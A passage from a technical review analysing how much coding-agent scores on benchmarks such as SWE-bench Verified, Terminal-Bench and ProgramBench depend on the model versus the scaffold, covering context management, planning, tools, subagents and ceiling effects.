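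These cases make it harder to say what causes a native advantage. Training in the scaffold could produce one, but so could a time limit or an editing tool that happens to suit the way the model tends to edit code. Telling these causes apart would require testing two versions of the model in the same scaffold, one trained in that scaffold and one trained in a different one. Thangarajah and colleagues trained Qwen3-Coder-30B only on Claude Code runs and compared it with the same model before that training.

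### Who gets the credit when a model writes the scaffold?

Sometimes the model also writes part of its scaffold. Live-SWE-agent starts with little more than a command line, much like mini-SWE-agent. Its prompt encourages the model to write new tools as it works, such as a search script tailored to the codebase, and to keep considering whether another would help. The model can then run these scripts like any other command.

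Meta-Harness changes the scaffold before the final test. A coding agent reads the source code, scores and logs of earlier scaffolds and writes a new version. The system tests that version, adds the results to the record and repeats the process. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* describes this as treating the scaffold as a search space. The result is an ordinary program that anyone can run with another model.

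The tools a model writes in Live-SWE-agent are best counted as the model's work, because in the formal definition writing a script is an action and the script becomes part of the state, like any other file. The scaffold contributes the part of the prompt that encourages the model to write tools. A tester can measure the effect of this encouragement by running the same model with and without it. The gain will probably depend on the model, since a weak model may waste time on tools that don't work. This dependence is an interaction between the model and the scaffold, so it can't be credited to either alone.

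Meta-Harness produces a scaffold written by a model. The model deserves credit for writing the code, but if the code raises an agent's score, that is a scaffold effect, just as it would be if a human engineer had written it. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, a scaffold rewritten this way also helped models that had no part in the rewriting, although only on the tasks used to develop it.

Researchers can also measure how much the model that writes a scaffold contributes, by changing that model and keeping the one that runs in the scaffold. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) describes such a setup, in which stronger models write scaffolds for weaker ones such as GPT-5.4-mini, though not for coding tasks. Nearly all the scaffolds use two simple techniques, enforcing a strict answer format and setting the temperature to zero. A human engineer could have added both, so a gain from these scaffolds doesn't necessarily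 require a highly capable author.

The effects of model and scaffold are harder to separate when a second model helps during the task. Thangarajah and colleagues had Qwen3-Coder-30B solve tasks in Claude Code, with and without a plan written beforehand. It resolved 42.8% of them with no plan, 48.2% with its own plan and 57.8% with a plan by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first 5.4 points of the gain came from adding a planning stage, which also gave Qwen up to 500 extra turns to explore the code, and the other 9.6 came from a better planner, although the paper attributes all 15 points to the quality of the plan. Treating Sonnet's plan as part of the scaffold would wrongly attribute those 9.6 points to scaffold design, when they came from changing the planning model.

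*Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) introduces a method that revises the scaffold's tools and its automatic responses to events as the model changes during reinforcement learning, then deploys the resulting model and scaffold together. On three benchmarks, the pair beats a model trained with the standard OpenHands scaffold. This comparison can't show how much of the gain would remain if either the model or the scaffold were replaced.

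### When "model effect" has a clear meaning

Separating the two contributions takes at least four scores, from the old and new models in the old and new scaffolds. Even then, there may be no single answer. These are the scores of Qwen3-Coder-30B before and after Thangarajah and colleagues trained it on Claude Code runs:

| Model | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.0 | 42.8 |
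| After training | 47.6 | 52.8 |

A team that moves from the untrained model in OpenCode to the trained model in Claude Code gains 6.8 points, but how much of the gain comes from each change depends on the order. If the team changes the model first, the trained model adds 1.6 points and Claude Code adds 5.2. If it changes the scaffold first, Claude Code lowers the score by 3.2 points and the trained model then adds 10.0. Averaging the two orders gives the model 5.8 points and the scaffold 1.0, but those averages don't describe any change the team could make.

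The effect of changing the model is well defined once the scaffold is specified. Training this model added 10.0 points in Claude Code and 1.6 in OpenCode. The model learned from Claude Code runs, so the 10.0 points should not be presented as a gain in general programming ability, but they are still a valid measure of the effect within Claude Code. Models can also be compared in a scaffold that writes its own tools, provided that every model starts with the same program and instructions.

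A claim that one model is better in general is reasonable when that model leads in every scaffold people might plausibly use. GPT-6 Astra beats DeepSeek V4 Pro by 2.7 to 54 points in all 12 combinations of scaffold and benchmark that Li and colleagues tested. But whether GPT-6 Astra beats Claude Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench 4 depends on the scaffold. If each model runs in the scaffold where it scored highest, GPT-6 Astra leads by only 3 points, or two tasks. That comparison is useful to a buyer who can choose any pair of model and scaffold, but it doesn't compare the models alone.

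Developers' own tables often mix the two kinds of comparison. Moonshot AI's model card for *Kimi K3* reports a score on the coding benchmark DeepSWE obtained with the company's own scaffold, Kimi Code, but takes most competitors' scores from the official leaderboard. That leaderboard also lists Kimi K3, with a score of 67.3 in mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold that Moonshot did not make.

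## Which parts of a scaffold change results

Replacing Claude Code with OpenCode changes the tools, the instructions, the handling of old history and much else at once. To find out which of these matter, researchers add or remove one part of a single scaffold at a time. Some parts change results by 15 points or more, but only with certain models or when the model has little room for its history.

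For *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a scaffold with a fixed loop and three replaceable parts: context management, planning and tools. They tested four open-weight models, Mistral Medium 3.5 and three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 (30, 120 and 550 billion parameters). Each model ran with five methods of context management at four window sizes, then once without planning and once without dedicated tools, for a total of 176 settings across two benchmarks. Each setting ran only once per task, so differences of less than about 4 points on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified could be random variation between runs. Results on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 are even less precise.

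Hu and colleagues instead started with mini-SWE-agent, added parts one by one, and then combined them all in a scaffold called NanoHarness. They tested each version with Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild each of 200 programs from scratch and can run the original to see how it behaves. The score for each program is the share of tests that the rebuilt program passes, so it isn't a resolve rate.

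### Keeping the history short enough

Every command and its output lengthen the history that the scaffold sends to the model. A run that opens several large files can fill a small context window before the model has changed any code. The scaffold that Fan and colleagues wrote has three mechanisms for preventing this:

- Elision replaces the output of an old command with a short placeholder.
- Recall saves the removed output to a file and gives the model a tool for reading it again.
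- Summarization asks the model to summarize the oldest part of the history, and the summary takes its place.

The study compared no context management, elision (removing old output) alone, elision with recall, summarization alone, and a staged method that combines elision, recall and summarization. With no management, a run ends in an error when the window is full. The staged method removes old output once the history passes 60% of the usable window, and summarizes only if the history still exceeds 85%. The task description and latest turns always stay intact.

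These are the resolve rates on SWE-bench Verified, averaged over the four models. The last column also averages over the four methods of management.

| Context window (tokens) | No management | With management |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 10.0% | 45.6% |
| 64,000 | 34.3% | 50.2% |
| 96,000 | 45.2% | 50.7% |
| 128,000 | 48.1% | 50.8% |

The benefit shrinks from about 36 points to 3 as the window grows, and from 9.5 points to 2.8 on Terminal-Bench. This is fairly clearly because larger windows overflow less often: 79% of the unmanaged runs on Verified overflowed the smallest window and 9% overflowed the largest, while no managed run overflowed at any size. Fan and colleagues also had a language model label each step. Managed agents searched, edited and tested in much the same order and proportions as unmanaged ones, but could continue for longer.

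The effect varied between models, which the averages don't show. At 128,000 tokens, context management still added about 6 points for the largest Nemotron model and 4 for the middle one, but almost nothing for the other two. So a window large enough for one model may be too small for another that takes more steps.

Recall was unnecessary. In 36 of the 64 settings where it was available, the model never used it to retrieve a removed output. Adding recall to elision lowered the success rate by an average of 0.4 points across both benchmarks.

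*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) reports a similar pattern with an even smaller context window. In this experiment, described earlier, a modified scaffold raised complete solutions from 43 to 72 out of 169 with a compressed version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The scaffold began shortening old tool output when the prompt reached half the window. It left the newest four outputs whole and kept only the beginning and end of older ones, with a limit that halved each time an output's age doubled. In one Django task, this cut an output from 26,684 characters to 512. The scaffold also checked separately for signs of a stall, such as a command that kept failing in the same way, and prompted the model to try something else.

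Lewis repeated the comparison on the same 169 tasks with larger windows:

| Context window (tokens) | Solved without the changes | Solved with the changes |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 |

In the smallest window, the changes to the scaffold led to 29 more solved tasks, while giving the unmodified scaffold the largest window led to 59 more. Comparisons between rows are less reliable than those within a row, because Lewis ran the three window sizes at different times, but a larger window is probably the first thing to try where one is available. The pattern was similar on 316 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where the changes raised the number solved from 31 to 72 in a window of 49,152 tokens but made no real difference in the largest window (101 without, 99 with). Lewis tested the changes only together, so some of the gain may come from the stall check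 rather than the shorter history.

Shortening the history can also lower scores. When Hu and colleagues added context compression to mini-SWE-agent, the ProgramBench score fell by 4.9 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 3.9 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They attribute the drop to the loss of detailed requirements and debugging information that the agent needed later. Compression also had little room to help, because the average prompt without it (total prompt tokens divided by steps) was only about 38,000 tokens for Qwen and 71,000 for DeepSeek, far below the 350,000-token budget they set. With compression, the agent took 41% fewer steps with Qwen and 62% fewer with DeepSeek, so it may also have stopped before the program was finished.

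### Making the model write a plan

In the scaffold by Fan and colleagues, planning means that the instructions tell the model to write a list of steps before it acts and to update the list with a special tool. The scaffold then adds the current plan to every prompt. The version without planning removes the instructions, the tool and the plan, though the model can of course still think ahead on its own. These are the results on SWE-bench Verified with a window of 128,000 tokens:

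| Model | Resolve rate without plan | Resolve rate with plan | Cost per task without plan | Cost per task with plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6% | 25.2% | $0.02 | $0.09 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6% | 44.0% | $0.25 | $0.34 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8% | 65.8% | $3.31 | $2.33 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 69.0% | 68.6% | $4.65 | $3.14 |

The smallest model gained 11.6 points, apparently because planning stopped it from ending runs early. With a plan, its median run length rose from five turns to 40, and the share of runs that ended without an edit fell from 69% to 28%. A plain instruction to keep working might have helped almost as much, but the experiment didn't include one.

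Fan and colleagues conclude that planning improves the accuracy of weaker models, but their conclusion rests on one model. The next weakest, with 120 billion parameters, scored 2.6 points lower with a plan, and more of its runs ended without an edit (24%, against 16% without a plan). The lower score could be due to chance, but it is not evidence that planning helps weaker models in general.

Planning cut the cost of running the two strongest models on Verified by about 30%. Most of the saving came from less repeated checking after the edit. The largest Nemotron model's median run fell from 108 turns to 74. Both models scored slightly lower with a plan, by 2.0 and 0.4 points, well within rerun variation. On Terminal-Bench, planning cut the cost by about 40% for Mistral but by under 4% for the largest Nemotron.

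Hu and colleagues added a simple to-do list to mini-SWE-agent and found small gains on ProgramBench with both models they tested. Instructions about testing may also matter little. Rombaut cites an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which prompts that added or removed test-writing changed a minimal scaffold's results by at most 2.6 points.

### Dedicated tools or only a command line

Fan and colleagues gave each model either a set of eight tools for reading, editing, searching, fetching web pages and running commands, or bash alone. The choice changed more than the list of tools. The file tools also refuse to edit a file that the model hasn't read, and they report syntax errors after each edit to a Python file. Here are the percentages of tasks solved:

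| Model | Verified, all tools | Verified, bash only | Terminal-Bench, all tools | Terminal-Bench, bash only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2 | 10.2 | 13.5 | 3.4 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0 | 42.4 | 28.1 | 23.6 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8 | 69.4 | 44.9 | 50.6 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6 | 45.4 | 37.1 | 43.8 |

The smallest model did much worse with bash alone, partly because it called a tool that the scaffold no longer offered. This ended 66% of its bash-only runs on Terminal-Bench.

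Mistral is the more surprising case because it had the highest score on Verified with all the tools but lost 23 points with bash alone. A third of its bash-only runs ended without any edit, compared with about 1% when it had all the tools. On Terminal-Bench it solved six more tasks with bash alone, although a gap that small in single runs could be chance. Even with all the tools, it used bash for 72% of its actions on Terminal-Bench, compared with 40% on Verified, so removing the other tools affected fewer of its actions. You therefore can't tell from a model's overall ability whether it needs dedicated tools. That seems to depend on how well it can do a particular kind of work from the command line.

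The largest Nemotron model scored 3.6 points higher on Verified when bash was its only tool, at about half the cost. The gain was significant after correction for multiple tests. With bash alone, the model wrote more code in each action, and the median size of its largest edit in a task rose from 18 lines to 54. It also returned less often to files it had already edited, 1.5 times per task instead of 4.6.

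The gap between models depends on the tools, as it does for the three sizes of GPT-5.4 in Terminus-2 and Codex. The largest Nemotron model beats Mistral by 24 points on Verified with bash alone, but trails it by 3 with all the tools.

Hu and colleagues added four dedicated tools to mini-SWE-agent for finding, reading, writing and editing files. On ProgramBench, the tools raised Qwen3.7-Max's score by 4.6 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 3.5. They may have helped even these strong models, which can manage without them on other tasks, because writing a whole program involves far more work on files than fixing a bug.

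### Finding the right code

Some scaffolds go further and give the model elaborate ways to search a codebase, such as a graph of how its parts depend on each other. *ContextBench* (2026) tests whether these help an agent find the right code. For 1,136 issues, experienced developers marked the code that someone would need to see in order to write the fix. The researchers then recorded which code each agent looked at. Recall is the share of the needed code that the agent viewed, precision is the share of the viewed code that was needed, and F1 combines the two. These are the results for whole files, with GPT-5 on 500 of the tasks:

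| Scaffold | Recall | Precision | F1 | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 47.2% |
| Agentless | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 45.2% |
| SWE-agent | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 49.0% |
| OpenHands | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 49.0% |
| Prometheus | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 51.2% |

Using ordinary shell commands, mini-SWE-agent found nearly as many of the needed files as the best scaffolds and opened far fewer irrelevant ones. According to the paper, this suggests that current scaffolds may be over-engineered for finding code.

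That is a fair conclusion about search, but the extra machinery may still be useful. Prometheus, which builds a graph of the repository, had the lowest precision but solved the most tasks, 20 more out of 500 than mini-SWE-agent. That lead could be luck, but the table provides no evidence that opening fewer irrelevant files leads to more fixes.

Agents also fail to use code they have found. Before submitting a patch, each agent had to list the code it considered essential, and it often left out needed code that it had viewed. In mini-SWE-agent, this loss was more than twice as large with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Devstral 2 as with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Better search tools wouldn't fix this, because the agents had already found the code.

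### Handing work to subagents

A subagent is a separate model run that the main agent starts for one piece of the work. In NanoHarness, it begins with an empty history and a limited set of tools, works on the same files as the main agent and returns a structured report. The main agent therefore gets the findings without the output that led to them.

Hu and colleagues tried two sets of subagents. The general set followed the usual stages of software development: requirements, architecture, coding, testing and repair. In the specialized set, which was suited to ProgramBench, subagents studied how the original program behaved, compared its output with the new version's, and reviewed the result before submission. The specialized subagents raised the score by 5.9 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 4.5 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, more than any other single part of the scaffold. The general ones lowered the score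 for both models.

More work alone doesn't explain the gain, since the general subagents increased tool calls by 51% for Qwen and 83% for DeepSeek, yet scores fell. Hu and colleagues suspect that these subagents added coordination work and produced documents that didn't match the detailed requirements. The specialized roles fit ProgramBench so closely that their success is weak evidence about whether subagents help with fixing bugs.

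With all its parts together, NanoHarness scored 50.3 using Qwen3.7-Max, 7.37 points more than mini-SWE-agent, and 51.4 using DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 6.21 points more. In one task, the agent had to rebuild jq, a program for processing JSON data. In mini-SWE-agent, it ran the original 133 times, often to test minor details, and its version passed 25% of the tests. In NanoHarness, it ran the original 43 times and its version passed 68%. When rebuilding calcurse, a calendar program, the agent in mini-SWE-agent tested the original too little, running it only three times before writing its own version, which passed 62% of the tests. In NanoHarness, it ran the original 45 times and its version passed 75%.

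The combined gain is smaller than the sum of the separate gains from the file tools and the specialized subagents, which is 10.5 points for Qwen and 8.0 for DeepSeek. These two parts may solve some of the same problems. The full version also includes context compression and the general subagents, both of which lowered scores when added separately. It might do better without them, but Hu and colleagues don't report that version.

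### Thirty-five releases of one scaffold

*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a scaffold improves steadily as its developers add to it. The study used Qwen Code, a scaffold that Alibaba designed for its Qwen models and updated about ten times a week. Each of 35 successive releases was run with the same model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice per task.

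The average resolve rate was 30.5%, with no significant upward trend across releases (p = 0.23). The best release, at 39%, was one of the earliest. Token use rose by over 70% between the first releases and the last.

Although scores showed no trend across releases, some releases were probably better than others, with later changes undoing earlier gains. When Ben Sghaier and colleagues repeated a run, 12.3% of task outcomes changed. At that rate, chance alone would spread the scores of 35 equally good releases over about 10 percentage points, but the actual scores ranged over 16, from 23% to 39%.

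It is hard to say which changes mattered. The resolve rate rose from 27% to 34% with one update, which included a five-line change to the default settings for how the model picks its next token. That change may have caused the rise, but by the same estimate, chance would produce a change of 7 points in one or two of the 34 steps between releases.

With 50 tasks, the experiment could also have missed a gradual improvement of a few points. Later releases took 18% more turns, which may have hurt their results under the ten-minute limit per task. Much of the development also had other aims. For example, one release added 4,740 lines of code to support more human languages, which was unlikely to help with Python bugs.

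### Why whole scaffolds differ less than their parts

Removing a part can lower a score by 15 or even 50 points, yet Liu and Han found that most differences between production scaffolds on Verified were under 5 points. This is probably because removing a part compares a scaffold with and without it, while swapping one mature scaffold for another usually compares two versions of the same part.

At 32,000 tokens, using any of the four context management methods instead of none raised the average resolve rate on Verified by about 36 points. The best and worst methods were only 1.4 points apart.

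Mature scaffolds also share most of their parts. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, identifies seven subsystems that all eleven include in some form. Rombaut found seven different strategies for compressing history, but any working strategy prevents overflow. On ProgramBench, OpenCode and Claude Code beat mini-SWE-agent by 7 to 9 points with both models, but scored within 0.7 points of each other. NanoHarness, which has only a few simple parts, came within about 2 points of both OpenCode and Claude Code.

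A larger gap can appear when a production scaffold lacks a safeguard, as when OpenCode failed to continue Qwen3.8-27B's cut-off responses. None of these experiments removed parts from Claude Code or OpenCode one at a time, which would be necessary to test the explanation directly.

Mini-SWE-agent can't shorten its history, but it still matched Claude Code to within 2 points on average in Liu and Han's tests on Verified. Leaving out part of a scaffold makes little difference if the failure it prevents is rare, and Lewis found that fewer than 1% of tasks ran out of room in a window of 262,144 tokens. Models that are good with bash can also do without dedicated tools. But mini-SWE-agent fell well behind on ProgramBench, and Hu and colleagues' wider comparison of ten models suggests that how much a minimal scaffold hurts results depends on both the model and the task.

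## Whether stronger models gain less from scaffolds

The team behind SWE-agent went on to write the much simpler mini-SWE-agent because newer models no longer needed most of the original's tools. If that trend continues, scaffold design will matter less with each generation of models. This prediction combines three claims:

- An elaborate scaffold adds less to a strong model's score than to a weak one's.
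- The difference is real, and not just a result of strong models scoring close to 100%.
- The pattern also holds for harder work than fixing bugs.

On bug fixing, the gains from scaffolds seem to have shrunk as models have improved, though by less than some published figures indicate. High scores explain only part of the shrinkage. On larger and more open-ended tasks, the limited evidence suggests that stronger models gain more from scaffolds.

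### When the scaffold looked decisive

In 2024, Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo in three setups on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. In the retrieval setup, a search program picked out files that resembled the issue text, and the model wrote a patch in one go. In the plain-shell setup, the model could run ordinary Linux commands and read the output. The third setup, SWE-agent, added special tools for searching, viewing and editing.

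| Setup | Tasks solved | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 8 | 2.7% |
| Plain shell, no demonstration | 22 | 7.3% |
| Plain shell with a demonstration | 33 | 11.0% |
| SWE-agent with a demonstration | 54 | 18.0% |

The score rose almost sevenfold with the same model. A little over half of the 15-point increase came from letting the model run commands, and the other 7 points came from SWE-agent's interface. The paper's introduction attributes 10.7 points to the interface, but that compares SWE-agent with a shell agent that had no demonstration of how to use its commands. SWE-agent scored 16.3% without a demonstration, so the interface added 9 points when neither agent had one and 7 points when both did.

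Editing was the main difficulty in the plain shell. To change a file, GPT-4 Turbo had to rewrite all of it or use sed, which is awkward for changes that span several lines. Neither method showed the result. When Yang and colleagues removed only SWE-agent's edit command, the score fell from 18.0% to 10.3%. Showing whole files instead of 100 lines at a time lowered the score from 18.0% to 12.7%.

A badly designed tool could be worse than none. One version of the search tool showed matches one at a time, as a text editor does for a human. The model tended to page through every match until it ran out of money or context. It solved 12.0% of the tasks with this tool and 15.7% with no search tool.

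Two years later, mini-SWE-agent resolves more than 74% of SWE-bench Verified with bash as its only tool, according to its PyPI page. Verified is a cleaner set of tasks than Lite, but most of the improvement over 11% must come from better models. Newer models can therefore work without special tools, but finding out whether they would still do better with them requires running each model in both kinds of scaffold.

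### Have the gains shrunk?

Hu and colleagues looked for such pairs on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. The table shows how many points three other scaffolds gained over mini-SWE-agent with the same model. (The paper labels the last scaffold simply "Tools".)

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 4 Sonnet | Claude 4 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score in mini-SWE-agent | 52.8% | 64.9% | 67.6% |
| Gain from SWE-agent | 9.6 | 4.1 | – |
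| Gain from OpenHands | 13.6 | 5.5 | – |
| Gain from "Tools" | 10.4 | 7.5 | 5.6 |

Every gain is smaller with the newer models, but the largest drop, in the OpenHands row, is probably misleading. A gain of 13.6 points means that OpenHands scored 66.4% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* (Wang, 2025) gives the agent's ordinary score as 60.6%, then describes raising it by running the agent several times on each issue and having a specially trained "critic" model choose the best patch. The 66.4% probably came from that method.

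A scaffold can legitimately include choosing among patches, but if the Claude 4 Sonnet result comes from a single attempt per issue, the two OpenHands gains come from different scaffolds. With the ordinary score of 60.6%, the gain falls only from 7.8 points to 5.5, a drop well within rerun variation.

The three rows also share the same mini-SWE-agent runs. If the run with Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored slightly low by chance, every gain in that column is too large, so the three declines are not independent evidence of the trend.

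There is a further problem with judging a model's strength by its score in the simple scaffold. These are the February 2026 results that Wizwand lists for six models on SWE-bench Verified:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent | Gain from SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.4 | 76.0 | 7.6 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 70.4 | 74.8 | 4.4 |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.4 | 74.2 | 3.8 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 70.8 | 73.2 | 2.4 |
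| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 71.1 | 70.6 | −0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.8 | 78.2 | 0.4 |

In this order, from lowest to highest mini-SWE-agent score, the gain shrinks almost steadily. If we rank the first five models by SWE-agent score instead, the best model gains the most and the worst gains the least. The two rankings support opposite conclusions because the gain is the difference between the two scores. A model that happens to do badly in mini-SWE-agent will look both weaker and more in need of an elaborate scaffold, so a fair test has to measure strength in some other way.

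Hu and colleagues tested whether stronger models gain less from scaffolds. They ranked five Qwen models and five DeepSeek models by an outside coding index, then ran each in mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on the same 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. With the Qwen models, OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent narrowed fairly smoothly from 6.0 points for the weakest to 2.7 for the strongest.

The lead falls from 18 tasks to 8. If 13% of tasks flip between identical runs, as in Liu and Han's tests, chance alone would typically change the difference between two such leads by about 9 tasks. The smooth decline across five models makes a real effect more likely, but the two end points alone wouldn't establish one.

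With the DeepSeek models, by contrast, OpenCode made little difference to DeepSeek-R1, helped DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1 more, and made almost no difference to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored 34.3% in OpenCode and 33.7% in mini-SWE-agent. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model must be capable enough to use a complex scaffold, but that a still more capable model no longer needs one for this kind of task. Run lengths fit this explanation. DeepSeek-R1 stopped after an average of 9 steps in OpenCode, half as many as in mini-SWE-agent, so it barely used the extra tools. DeepSeek-V3 went from 16 steps in mini-SWE-agent to 36 in OpenCode.

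A larger set of recent models comes from Ramp, a business-software company, which compared native scaffolds with a generic one that offers only bash. micjm's *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (2026), a blog post, compares the results with each model's score on Artificial Analysis's general intelligence index. These are the three largest losses in the generic scaffold and the three best results there:

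| Model | Index | Native scaffold | Generic scaffold | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |

Across all 13 models, higher index scores went with smaller losses. The relationship falls just short of the usual significance threshold (p = 0.051) and accounts for 30% of the variation in losses. The other 70% is large enough to matter when choosing a scaffold. GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder have almost the same index score, yet one loses 9.8 points and the other 0.8. Terra loses exactly as much as GPT-6 Luna, although its index score is twice as high.

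The developer may matter as much as the model's strength. Without their native scaffold, both GPT models in the table lose almost 10 points, while both Claude models do about as well or better. Perhaps Codex adds more than Claude Code does, or Claude models are better at using bash. Models from one developer also share much of their training and the same native scaffold, so they are not independent observations, and the true p-value is probably higher than 0.051.

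Stronger models probably gain less from scaffolds on average when the task is to fix a bug, but a model's strength poorly predicts how much that particular model will gain. Among the four models that Fan and colleagues ran with all their tools, Mistral Medium 3.5 scored highest on Verified and lost the most points without the tools. In *Harness-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol's scores still varied by 6.6 points across scaffolds.

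### How much of the shrinkage is a ceiling effect?

A model that already solves nearly everything has few points left to gain. *Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?* (Jain, 2026) reports an extreme case. Jain asked OpenAI's Codex to build a small web service that takes customers' product searches, passes them to an ordering system and publishes one of the results to a message queue. In half of the runs, the agent also had what Jain calls a "behavioral harness", made up of formal specifications, examples and tools for testing its work as it went along. A run counted as a success only if the finished service passed all 178 acceptance tests, which a separate program ran.

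| Model | Successful runs without the additions | Successful runs with the additions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The improvement for Luna, the cheaper model, is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.003 by Fisher's exact test). It agrees with an observation in the software writer Martin Fowler's *Fragments* (2026) that attention to scaffolds makes weaker models useful. But Luna's failures were mostly small. According to *Harnesses pay where models vary* (2026), an AI agent's summary of the experiment, the rejected services passed 94.8% of the tests. A typical fault was returning the wrong status code after a timeout. The additions may therefore have helped mainly by stating the requirements more precisely.

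For Sol, the additions multiplied the cost by about seven and produced no visible benefit. The experiment could not have shown a benefit, because Sol succeeded in all ten runs without them. Its true success rate may still be below 100%, since an agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 35% chance of ten successes in a row. A developer with this particular task has good reason to use Sol without the additions, but the result provides almost no evidence about whether they would help Sol on a task it often fails.

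The same problem exists in a milder form well below 100%. Suppose a scaffold raises a weak model from 50% to 60% and a strong one from 85% to 90%. The strong model gains half as many points. On the log-odds scale that Bulut used, the gains are:

- weak model: ln(60/40) − ln(50/50) = 0.41 − 0 = 0.41
- strong model: ln(90/10) − ln(85/15) = 2.20 − 1.73 = 0.46

By this measure, the strong model gains slightly more. The scaffold also eliminates a third of the strong model's failures, compared with a fifth of the weak model's. So even if the scaffold adds half as many points to the strong model, it doesn't necessarily contribute less to the agent's ability.

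Flawed tasks strengthen the effect by lowering the real ceiling. Brand and Denain of Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that 5 to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were incorrect, ambiguous or impossible. If only 95% of tasks were solvable, an agent at 90% would have just 5 points left to gain. Counting only the solvable tasks, the weak model in the example would gain 0.43 logits and the strong model 0.75. (The best agents now score 97% on Verified, so they must pass some of the flawed tasks, or the estimate was too high.)

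The right scale depends on the purpose. Points are better for a company that wants to know how many more bugs its agent will fix, because a smaller gain in points means fewer additional fixes. Log-odds are better for judging whether strong models need scaffolds less. Converting a benchmark's overall score to log-odds is approximate, because tasks vary in difficulty, but it is good enough to check whether the ceiling on scores explains the results above.

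Measuring gains in percentage points rather than log-odds doesn't explain why they shrink in the leaderboard results that Hu and colleagues collected. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet, SWE-agent's gain falls from 0.39 to 0.18 logits, about the same proportion as in points. The gain from "Tools" falls from 0.43 to 0.35, and to 0.27 with Claude 4 Opus. These scores are between 52% and 74%, and a point is worth roughly the same in log-odds throughout that range. OpenHands' gain falls from 0.57 to 0.25, but only from 0.32 to 0.25 if we use its ordinary score with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

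A ceiling effect is also an unlikely reason why DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored almost the same in OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, since it failed about two-thirds of the tasks in both. In Ramp's tests, the models that lost least in the generic scaffold scored between 57% and 73% there, which left plenty of room for higher scores in their native scaffolds.

The ceiling matters much more when scores are close to 100%. Liu and Han found that Claude Code led mini-SWE-agent by 2 points with Claude Opus 5.5, a gap that could be due to chance. On the logit scale, that lead is 0.37, nearly as large as SWE-agent's 9.6-point lead over mini-SWE-agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Small gaps between scaffolds at scores around 95% are therefore poor evidence that strong models have stopped gaining from scaffolds.

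Memorization is another possible cause of shrinking gains on Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead. If newer models have memorized more of the benchmark's fixes, a scaffold's advantage would shrink on Verified even if it stayed the same on a company's private code.

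### Larger and more open-ended tasks

Hu and colleagues also ran the same ten models on ProgramBench and GitTaskBench. ProgramBench asks agents to rebuild whole programs, and they used a random sample of 70 of its 200 tasks. GitTaskBench has 54 tasks in which the agent must work out a goal and use an existing repository to achieve it.

On ProgramBench, OpenCode did not help weaker models more than stronger ones. Only the newest models, such as Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, consistently did better with OpenCode than with mini-SWE-agent. Across all 200 tasks, OpenCode's lead was 8.8 points with Qwen3.7-Max and 7.3 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On SWE-bench Pro, its lead with the same two models was only 2.7 and 0.7 points. The pattern on GitTaskBench was similar to that on ProgramBench, except that the DeepSeek models benefited earlier, from DeepSeek-V3.1 onward.

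The paper offers two explanations for the contrast with bug fixing. A typical SWE-bench Pro fix changes a few functions by a familiar routine, while a ProgramBench task can require tens of thousands of lines of code and many decisions about what to do next. Developers may also have trained their models specifically on bug fixing, which would make them less dependent on a scaffold for those tasks. If the second explanation is right, gains from scaffolds on open-ended tasks could also shrink once developers train for them.

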